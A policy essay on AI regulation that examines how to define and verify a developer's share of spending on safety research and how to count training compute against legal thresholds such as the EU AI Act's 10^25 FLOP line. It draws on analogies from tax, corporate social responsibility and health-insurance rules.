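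The measurement period matters because the safety share can change when the amount of safety work doesn't. A large training run can fill a developer's chips for weeks, and when it ends, the safety share jumps. One week in July may or may not have been typical of Anthropic's year. A developer that could pick its own week would pick one between training runs. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would show how the share varies, and a legal minimum could then apply to the average over a year.

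A company's safety share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in staff or chips. If a company had 15 per cent of its researchers working on safety and gave them 6 per cent of its chips, both numbers would be accurate, and neither would obviously be the right one. The share measured in dollars would fall between the two, closer to 6 per cent, because chips account for most of the cost of research at the largest developers. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, sorts AI companies' spending into computing power for R&D, other computing power, staff and everything else, but cannot separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

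### What counts as safety research

Even once the denominator is settled, the drafter still has to define which spending or compute counts toward the numerator. This is hard because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell.

Training models to follow instructions is the hardest case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which had mostly continued whatever text it received. OpenAI had people rank the model's answers, then trained it to produce the kind they ranked highly. The work came out of alignment research, and the resulting models were more truthful and produced less abusive text, but they were also far more useful. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was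 more than a hundred times larger. Every developer now does some version of this training and would do so even if no one cared about safety. A rule that counts it as safety spending will give companies credit for building their product.

Even interpretability research can help capabilities, though it looks more clearly like safety work because a customer gets little from a paper on a model's internal workings. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small circuits that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao, Saab and colleagues used a test based on this ability to find what a rival type of model was missing, then designed a better one. This doesn't make interpretability capability research, but it does show that a definition of safety work excluding anything that could ever help capabilities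 would exclude nearly everything.

Preventing the theft of a dangerous model protects the public, but it also protects an asset that was very expensive to train, so a developer would pay for much of this security anyway. A spending rule should target the extra protection against the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, but company accounts don't list that spending separately.

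Misuse filters mostly aren't research. Once a company has built one, the cost of running it depends on how many people use the product, so if filters counted as safety spending, a developer's safety share would rise whenever sales did. Dean and Larsen sensibly put these filters in a separate category.

A project has to be classified by its effects, because an auditor can't check what the researchers intended, and if intentions counted, every project proposal would soon mention safety. Checking whether a project raised a safety score wouldn't help much either, since some safety benchmarks largely track general capability. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, and for this reason calls its 6 per cent figure conservative. Dean and Larsen are much stricter, counting computing power as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities,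 whatever it does for safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

The strict test suits their purpose of verifying that developers have slowed down, but it would do some harm in a rule meant to increase safety work. A technique that made models both more honest and slightly more useful would earn no credit, so a developer trying to meet its quota would drop it in favour of something with no commercial value. Some of the best safety work has both kinds of benefit, so this is another case of the multitask problem. Anthropic's test avoids this, but it requires someone to judge which effect is larger, and for now the company makes that judgement itself.

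A workable accounting definition would probably sit between the two. It might count a project if its main product is a reduction in the risk of severe harm or evidence about that risk, if the developer would have little commercial reason to do it on that scale, and if the developer wrote down beforehand what the project is meant to find out or fix. The definition would explicitly exclude training models for release, the running costs of filters, and ordinary corporate security. The drafter can borrow a definition of "research" from the OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard guide to R&D statistics, which requires work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Running last year's safety tests on this year's model may be essential, but it isn't novel. If the legislature wants to encourage such testing, it should say so and count it separately.

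### A 20 per cent rule and a $10 billion budget

The table uses invented amounts to illustrate the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research. The broad definition counts anything that plausibly makes a model safer or more dependable, and the narrow one counts only the kind of work just described.

| Budget line | Total | Counted under the broad definition | Counted under the narrow definition |
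|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including large training runs | $6.8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Training models to follow instructions | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0 |
| Security | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | 0 |
| Misuse filters | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 |
| Reliability testing | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 0 |
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
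| Interpretability | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $3.2 billion (32%) | $0.5 billion (5%) |

A 20 per cent rule requires the developer to spend $2 billion on safety. Under the broad definition, it passes on the first day with $1.2 billion to spare. It could shut down its alignment research, its tests for dangerous abilities and its interpretability team, spend the money on a bigger training run, and still report 27 per cent.

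Under the narrow definition, the developer is $1.5 billion short. If it moves the money from capability research, it has to quadruple its safety work and cut capability research by about a fifth. If it adds new money instead, the total budget grows too, so it needs $1.875 billion, the solution to (0.5 + x)/(10 + x) = 0.2. Either way, within a year it needs a great many researchers who may not exist yet. The cheapest option is to rename the $1.2 billion instruction-training group "applied alignment", which is not an absurd name given where the technique came from. The developer then has only $300 million left to find.

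The two definitions produce shares that differ by 27 percentage points, which is more than the entire requirement. The civil servant who later writes the definition can therefore have more effect on what the rule requires than the legislators who choose between 15 and 20 per cent.

### Tax cuts, charity and health insurance

Governments have required minimum shares in other fields, and economists have studied how companies responded. These cases are analogies, because the industries, rewards and penalties differ from those in AI development.

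The closest case is a Chinese scheme that cuts the corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent for qualifying high-technology companies. From 2008, a company needed R&D spending of at least 3 per cent of sales if its sales were above 200 million yuan, 4 per cent if they were between 50 and 200 million, and 6 per cent if they were lower. The tax saving could exceed the cost of reaching the threshold. For example, a hypothetical company with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 40 million and R&D at 2 per cent of sales would need another 3 million yuan of R&D spending and would save about 4 million in tax.

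Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found in tax records that reported R&D bunched just above the thresholds. Chinese accounts place R&D under administrative expenses. If companies were doing more research, their other administrative expenses had no reason to change at the threshold. Those expenses fell there, which suggests that companies were relabelling ordinary overheads as R&D. The study estimates that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D.

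That is a lot of relabelling, but most of the reported research was real, and the study found that research raised productivity. In its simulations, a threshold stimulates research more effectively than a tax credit where relabelling is common. This is presumably partly because a credit pays for every relabelled yuan, while a threshold pays nothing more once a company has reached it.

I would be wary of applying the 24 per cent figure to AI. Chinese companies chose whether to aim for the tax cut, and those far below the threshold could ignore it. A mandatory 20 per cent rule would bind every covered developer, including those furthest below it, which have the strongest reason to relabel other work as safety. It is also much easier to distinguish an office manager's salary from a research expense than alignment from product training.

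Since 2014, India has required companies above certain thresholds for net worth, sales or profit to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes, or explain why they haven't. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies which had been spending less than 2 per cent increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more reduced it. The legal minimum seems to have become the normal amount, and a company that had been spending more could cut back to it and still call itself compliant.

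This risk affects where to set the minimum for AI developers. A legislature worried about burdening them might choose an easy figure, say 5 per cent of research computing power. Anthropic, at 6 per cent, could then cut its share slightly and still comply. A 20 per cent minimum carries little of this risk as long as no large developer is above it, but it does nothing to stop companies relabelling other work as safety. Drafters can make cuts less likely by requiring companies to publish their actual share, not just whether they met the minimum.

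In the United States, the Affordable Care Act sets a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that health insurers spend on medical claims and improvements in care. The numerator is therefore a cost. The minimum is 80 per cent for insurance sold to individuals and small groups, and 85 per cent for insurance sold to large groups. Insurers that fall short owe their customers a rebate. Congress wanted insurers to keep less for overheads and profit, and hoped premiums would fall.

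Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80 per cent of premiums on claims or rebate the shortfall, and it collects $100 and pays $70 in claims. It can cut the premium to $87.50 and keep $17.50 for overheads and profit. It can instead pay a $10 rebate and keep $20, or let claims rise to $80, perhaps by bargaining less hard with hospitals, and also keep $20. Bargaining is expensive and unpopular, so letting claims rise has some appeal. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that claims rose nearly one for one with an insurer's distance below the threshold. They rose by about 7 per cent in the individual market and 2 per cent in the group market, and premiums did not change.

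No insurer needed to falsify anything, because the claims were real and in the right category. An audit would have found nothing wrong. A safety-share rule has the same weakness, since it measures the spending or compute that goes into safety work and not what the work achieves. The company's ratio would fall if a team found a way to run its tests with a tenth of the chips, and rise if the team ran every test ten times.

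### Closing the routes

Each of the usual repairs blocks some of these routes and leaves others open.

A closed list of eligible activities does the most to prevent relabelling. India's company law lists the causes that count, and the accompanying rules exclude anything a company does in the normal course of its business. An equivalent exclusion in an AI rule would remove instruction training from the numerator, and the share for the developer in the table would fall from 32 per cent to 5 per cent. However, lists go out of date. One written in 2022 would probably have omitted much of today's work on supervising AI agents, and researchers with a new idea would have had to wait for an amendment before their employer got credit for it. An expert body could revise the list every year, but developers would lobby it.

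An itemised ledger makes it possible to check how a company categorises its computing power. In Dean and Larsen's version, each entry records who ran the job, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. The company publishes descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used, and an outside auditor verifies all of this. If a fifth of the claimed computing power is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has only about a 0.1 per cent chance (0.8³⁰) of missing it entirely. If a twentieth is mislabelled, that chance rises to about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰). These odds assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries penalties, initially in the safety framework that Senate Bill 53 requires and later in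 financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation.

They don't claim that their basic system would withstand determined cheating, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. That may be accurate enough to show whether a developer has cut its capability research from two thirds of its computing power to a fifth, the kind of change they have in mind. It is much less reassuring when the share being measured is itself 4 or 6 per cent.

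Counting only safety work above a baseline prevents companies from meeting the target with what they were already doing, but the incentive can be weak if the baseline rises with the company's own spending. When the United States introduced a tax credit for research in 1981, it paid 25 per cent of a company's spending above its own average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned a growing company 25 cents at once, but it also raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced the company's credit by about 8 cents a year, or 25 cents in total. The company gained only from having the money earlier, which at an interest rate of 10 per cent was worth about 4 cents on the dollar. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a base tied to the mid-1980s. For AI, a fixed baseline from before anyone had proposed the rule would work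 best, though few developers have figures for those years, and new companies have none. Baselines also put developers that were already doing the most at a disadvantage, because they have the most to exceed.

Measuring in compute-hours, meaning hours of chip time, leaves somewhat less room for accounting judgment. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A company can argue about how to divide an executive's salary, but whether its chips were running a job at a given time is a matter of fact. However, developers use several kinds of chip, so the rule needs official conversion rates. It also gives no credit for hiring people, and it makes the insurers' trick especially cheap. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 per cent of computing power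 is idle. If the company could fill all of that with pointless repeats of old safety tests, its safety share of research would rise from 4 out of 68 to 11 out of 75, or from 6 to 15 per cent, for little more than the price of the electricity. Some idle chips are broken or held in reserve, so the real gain would be smaller. A rule can exclude repeated runs, but someone then has to decide which repeats were scientifically necessary.

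Grants to outsiders are the hardest payments to relabel, because the money leaves the company. They also fund people who can publish unwelcome results. A developer could still reduce its real spending by paying in credits for its own models, valued at list price, which may be several times what they cost to supply. A drafter can require cash, and can have an independent body choose the recipients so that the money doesn't go only to friendly ones. A more serious problem is that grants can meet a small part of the quota at most, because universities and non-profit groups could not spend enough money well at short notice. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI. The developer in the worked example would owe $2 billion every year, two hundred times as much.

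If I had to choose two of these, I would choose the closed list and the ledger. In the worked example, the choice of definition changes the result by 27 points, more than any other choice, and a definition that nobody can check against records won't stay effective for long. Compute-hours are a good unit for the ledger, provided it also records staff. A baseline can wait until there are trustworthy figures to build it from.

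Dean and Larsen's larger proposal avoids the numerator problem by limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research and letting the developer decide how to use the rest. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 per cent of the total to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The developer would only have to prove that the remaining work isn't capability research, not that any of it is safety research. However, a developer could comply by selling more and doing no additional safety work, so the limit could buy time but wouldn't ensure that the safety research gets done.

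### Why a share rule might still be worth having

The Chinese evidence suggests that a minimum share could increase real safety spending even if companies relabel other work to meet it. Suppose the developer in the table faced the narrow definition and relabelled at the rate estimated for the Chinese companies. About $1.5 billion of the $2 billion it reported would be real safety spending, three times what it spends now. If it relabelled half of the $2 billion, its safety spending would still double. Given the problems above, a legislator might reasonably want to drop the rule. Developers could partly evade it, and it would be unfair to honest rivals, but it would still increase safety work, and it is not clear which alternative would increase it more.

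Competition also discourages developers from acting alone, because one that moves a fifth of its research to safety falls behind companies that don't. A rule that binds every large developer removes much of that disadvantage, at least among those the state can regulate. This argument holds whether or not 20 per cent is the right figure, provided every developer is doing less than it would if it could be sure the others would do the same.

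A legal minimum could do the most good by strengthening safety teams within their own companies. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's safety team lost its pledged 20 per cent of compute through a series of refused requests for chips. Each refusal probably looked reasonable at the time because a product launch seemed to need the chips more. The team had no way to enforce a public pledge, whereas it would have had the support of the company's own lawyers if the minimum had been law. Dean and Larsen make a similar point about disclosure. They expect chief executives and boards who must sign these numbers to start checking them internally.

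Meeting a minimum share of spending or compute does not make the safety research good. A company can sincerely spend $2 billion on it, learn very little, and still comply. That is a reason to keep the penalties modest and not to let compliance count as proof of safety in court.

It also suggests that a legislature could require the ledger and the public report for two years, under one definition, before setting any minimum. The legislature would then know whether developers are at 3 per cent or 13, and how much the figure varies from month to month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed outside evaluators who will monitor figures like its 6 per cent, and Business Today notes that the industry still has no standard method for producing them. Developers who expect a minimum to follow will have some reason to keep their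 early figures low, but if a company under-reports its safety work, its customers and its own safety staff will see the low figure.

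## Deciding what counts as training compute

A compute trigger has much the same weakness as a safety share, because a developer can dispute what counts as training just as it can dispute what counts as safety. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The developer then has to assess and limit the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer estimates the total, and first has to decide which computation to include.

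### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

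The biggest mistakes come from choosing the wrong P. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token, so P should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active number and 6.0 × 10^25 with the total, so using the total would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. D can also be miscounted, because it includes repeated tokens. A model that goes through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times has trained on 10 trillion.

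The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

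The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated from hardware use as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. A company's records should show N and L. H depends on the number format, because chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. U is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, so a developer that guesses it can be wrong by a factor of two or three. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit peak speed and 9.9 × 10^24 at its 8-bit peak speed. The estimate from the model's design is 3.3 × 10^24.

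Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). Their annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which can change whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25. For example, if the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 11.9 × 10^24, the geometric mean is just over the threshold and the harmonic mean is just under it.

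Reporting both figures also helps to catch omissions. The hardware figure covers everything that ran on the developer's chips, while the design figure covers only the stages the developer chose to include, so a large gap between them needs explaining. However, the hardware figure can't separate different activities on the same chips, and it leaves out work done on another company's chips.

### A model just under the line

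Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens. (All figures in this example are invented.) Six times 200 billion times 8 trillion is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 per cent below the 10^25 threshold. The training would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 28 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An engineer who assumed 45 per cent utilisation would calculate 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP from the same records and conclude that the model was over the threshold.

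The developer also used 0.2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on tasks, and 1.3 × 10^24 for synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote for this one to train on. The other model is the same size, so each token it wrote took about 400 billion operations. This produced 3.25 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best tenth.

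| What the developer counts | Running total (10^24 FLOP) | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | 9.6 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 9.8 | No |
| Plus writing the synthetic data it kept | 9.93 | No |
| Plus writing the synthetic data it threw away | 11.1 | Yes |
| Plus training the model that wrote the data (10) | 21.1 | Yes |

The developer could defend any of these totals, and the model is the same in every row.

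### What a count can leave out

The choice of which stages to count used to matter less. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind recall that when the EU was drafting its AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers have since moved more of the work into other stages, and they can keep compute out of the regulator's count by putting it in any stage the rule ignores.

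Abandoned training runs are the most familiar example. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI developers, published principles for counting training compute in 2024. Its *Issue Brief* leaves out discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them. This seems right for ordinary failures, because the trigger uses compute as a proxy for capability, and wasted compute doesn't make a model more capable.

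The amounts can also be small. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes a search for the best setting in one late stage of training. The search ran four candidates on 256 chips each for 36 hours, which is about 37,000 chip-hours, three quarters of them spent on discarded candidates. Training as a whole took roughly 1.4 million chip-hours.

A developer hasn't really discarded a training run if it starts the next run from the same parameters or trains the next model on the old model's output. A rule should count any run that contributed anything to the final model beyond what the staff learned from it. It should also require developers to list their abandoned runs, because otherwise nobody can check which ones were abandoned.

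Excluding teacher models leaves a much larger gap in the count. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", which takes far less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers cite DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. Counting the teacher would raise DistilBERT's total more than thirtyfold. The Forum would count separately trained models separately, such as a chat model and the safety filter attached to it. That makes sense for a filter, which adds nothing to what the chat model can do, but applying the same principle to a teacher would leave out most of the compute behind the student's abilities.

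Counting all of every teacher's compute would cover too many models, because a tiny model for phones would exceed the threshold if a very large model had taught it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the Commission's study, recommends using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Some over-counting is therefore tolerable, but reviewing many phone models would not help a regulator. One compromise would be to count the teacher's compute only if the student's own training compute exceeds some floor, perhaps a tenth of the threshold.

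If a rule counts only compute used on the developer's own chips, the developer can also avoid it by buying synthetic data from another company's model or paying a contractor to run the reinforcement learning. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25 per cent of the main training budget. Erben and colleagues would treat data a company makes and data it buys the same way, by excluding both. Counting both would be just as consistent and harder to exploit. The buyer may not know how much compute the seller used or how many outputs it rejected, so the rule would need a standard estimate for sellers that won't disclose this.

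Almost any rule has to exempt public material, because nobody can trace the compute behind every text on the internet. A developer could exploit this by training a large base model, publishing it, then building its next product on that "public" model, whose compute would count as zero. The exemption should therefore not cover models that the developer or an affiliate released in, say, the past two years. This doesn't penalise openness, since a closed rival that builds on its own base model also has to count that model's compute.

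### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for costing less than $6 million to train, but that figure comes from a narrow count. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the later stages. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million. The same passage discloses that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The figure therefore understates the cost of developing the model.

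The programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepSeek's statement that it distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series of models. By DeepSeek's own numbers, including R1's training would add little to V3's cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 chips running for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, but that is V3's own base, which the $5.576 million already covers. Adding all of R1's training therefore brings V3 to $5.87 million. This is only a rough check, because R1 came out a month after V3 and the model used for distillation was presumably an earlier version.

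The reported hours are plausible as well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's design that training would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. But its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour. A trigger set in dollars therefore needs an official price per chip-hour, or a developer could stay below it by renting cheaply from a friendly supplier.

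The remaining omission, research and failed experiments, is the largest, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check its size because the company gives no total. The research and experiments would have had to use about twice as much compute as the final training to bring V3 up to the EU's threshold.

Outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute for disclosure. Erben and colleagues and the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers both put the compute for R1's extra training at about a fifth of the total or of the base model's, but DeepSeek's chip-hours suggest about 5 per cent.

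### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main run, later training, and generating any synthetic data that isn't public. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it combines several models' parameters into one, it counts the compute used to train each. Under these rules, the illustrative model's total is 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

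The guidelines then list work that a developer may leave out:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the training of teacher models;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
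- the writing of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- repeated calculations that only save memory.

The last exemption matches the Forum's and has the same rationale, which is that recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them uses more operations without producing a better model. Repeating the whole first pass adds about two operations to the six, or a third, so counting it would penalise companies for having less memory.

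Two of the other exemptions are easy to exploit. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data. But a developer can recognize its own synthetic data, and the one in the example could publish its 325 billion tokens, arguably drop the whole 1.3 × 10^24, and report 9.8 × 10^24. The exemption for teacher models is larger. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from three months earlier, did not list it. A company can now train a teacher far above the threshold and sell only a student below it. The teacher may still fall under the Act if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product, but the Commission would have to argue case by case that teaching a student qualifies.

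A developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. This is generous compared with the 5 per cent that the draft and the Forum both used, though their figure covered only the combined effect of approximations. The true total in the example is 16 per cent above 9.6 × 10^24, so a developer that forgot to count the synthetic data and reinforcement learning would still be within the margin. A developer that knowingly left them out would not be using its best judgement, and it has to document its assumptions. Any developer that reports more than about 7.7 × 10^24 could be over the threshold without having broken the accuracy rule, and should expect the regulator to ask for the full calculation.

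Developers must make the estimate before the main run starts, because they allocate chips well in advance. If the estimate exceeds the line, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total, including after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it crosses the line. A developer above the line can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it can't use its safeguards as evidence. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

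A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the illustrative model, a third would be 3.7 × 10^24. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the test relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one.

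A third is a high threshold, though, because the modifications that change a model most can use far less compute. If another company had turned V3 into R1, it would have used about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3 and had no obligations under this test. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers give the example of OpenAI's o1, which they think took less than 10 per cent more compute than GPT-4o. It scored 77 per cent on a hard science test where GPT-4o scored 48, partly because it spends longer on each answer. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion for now. A legislature that copies the criterion should at least add successive modifications together, or companies will split a large one into several.

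### Work done only to reduce risk

A trigger that counts safety work can discourage developers from doing it. Suppose the illustrative developer had published its synthetic data and stood at 9.8 × 10^24. Another 0.3 × 10^24 of training to make the model refuse dangerous requests would take it over the threshold, and the easiest way to avoid the EU's duties would be to skip that training. The obvious remedy is to exempt work that only reduces risk.

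An exemption for safety training would give the developer a reason to call its reinforcement learning "safety training", which would restart the dispute over how to define safety research. Erben and colleagues advise against the exemption for that reason. The Commission exempts testing but not safety training. This line is sensible because an auditor can check whether a job changed the model's parameters without asking why. If the developer trains the model on the failures its testers found, that training counts, and the tests were no longer purely diagnostic.

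The discouragement is also weaker than it first appears. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1 per cent as much compute as its main run, and safety was only part of that fine-tuning. The Allen Institute for AI further trained the same base model on human-style preferences, using about a hundred-thousandth of the main run's compute. On those figures, counting safety training would affect only developers within about a per cent of the threshold. Much other safety work, such as building filters, isn't counted anyway because it produces a separate model.

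This could change if safety training grows along with the rest of reinforcement learning. Researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If safety training used more compute, counting it would discourage it more, but exempting it would let a developer hide more. A legislature that still wanted an exemption could cap it at, say, 2 per cent of total compute, so that relabelling could never lower a model's counted compute by more than that.

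### One label for each activity

Drafters could also require developers to give an activity the same label in every report they file. Otherwise, a company subject to both a compute trigger and a minimum safety share might label a large experimental training run in two ways. It could call the run exploratory research for the trigger, so that it doesn't count as training, and product development for the safety share, so that it stays out of the research budget. With a single label, the run would either count toward the trigger or be included in the research budget.

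This works only where the incentives conflict. If the trigger exempted safety training, both rules would reward the label "safety", so a company could relabel its reinforcement learning as safety training and benefit under both while keeping its paperwork consistent. That is a further reason to count safety training towards the trigger.

Different laws will keep using different definitions, so the label should describe the job rather than its legal status. In the ledger that Dean and Larsen propose, a job's label might be "reinforcement learning, released model" or "evaluation, no training", and each law could specify which labels count. A company should use the same labels when it claims tax relief for research or describes its spending to investors, because it may want to describe the job differently there. If it uses two labels for one job, the regulator could apply whichever is worse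 for the company.

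## Setting the thresholds that decide which developers are covered

Once drafters have decided how a law will count training compute, they have to choose the total at which duties begin and decide whether compute should be the test at all. Most rules now in force or under debate set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and several add a company-size test.

| Rule | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
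| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models below the line | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer: has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. Large frontier developer: also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | In force since January 2026 |
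| New York, RAISE Act | As amended in 2026, much the same two tests as California | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Base tier, plus a reported $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months and $50 million of revenue | As above |
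| FRONTIER Act, very large | Base tier, plus a reported $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue | As above |
| Anthropic's proposal | Models above 10^25 FLOP from large developers | Proposed since June 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan federal bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. The bill counts compute from the original training run and any later "substantial modification", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal bill would override all three state laws on those subjects, so its threshold matters more than any state's.

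### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for starting with compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers plan the amount in advance, so they can notify a regulator before training a large model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold excludes universities and most small companies without a special exemption. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million.

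Heim and Koessler give the threshold a limited role. A model above it should prompt a notification and then closer scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment. The results should help determine what precautions the developer must take. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other metrics as the technology changes.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against compute triggers but concede that nobody has yet devised a better proxy based on a model's properties. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would reward developers for not testing for them, since a company that never ran the tests would never fall under the rule. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

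### Why capable models can fall below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single numerical scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test, and estimate g at about six. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, well under the EU's line. If g were only three, it would still drop below 10^25 in a little over two years.

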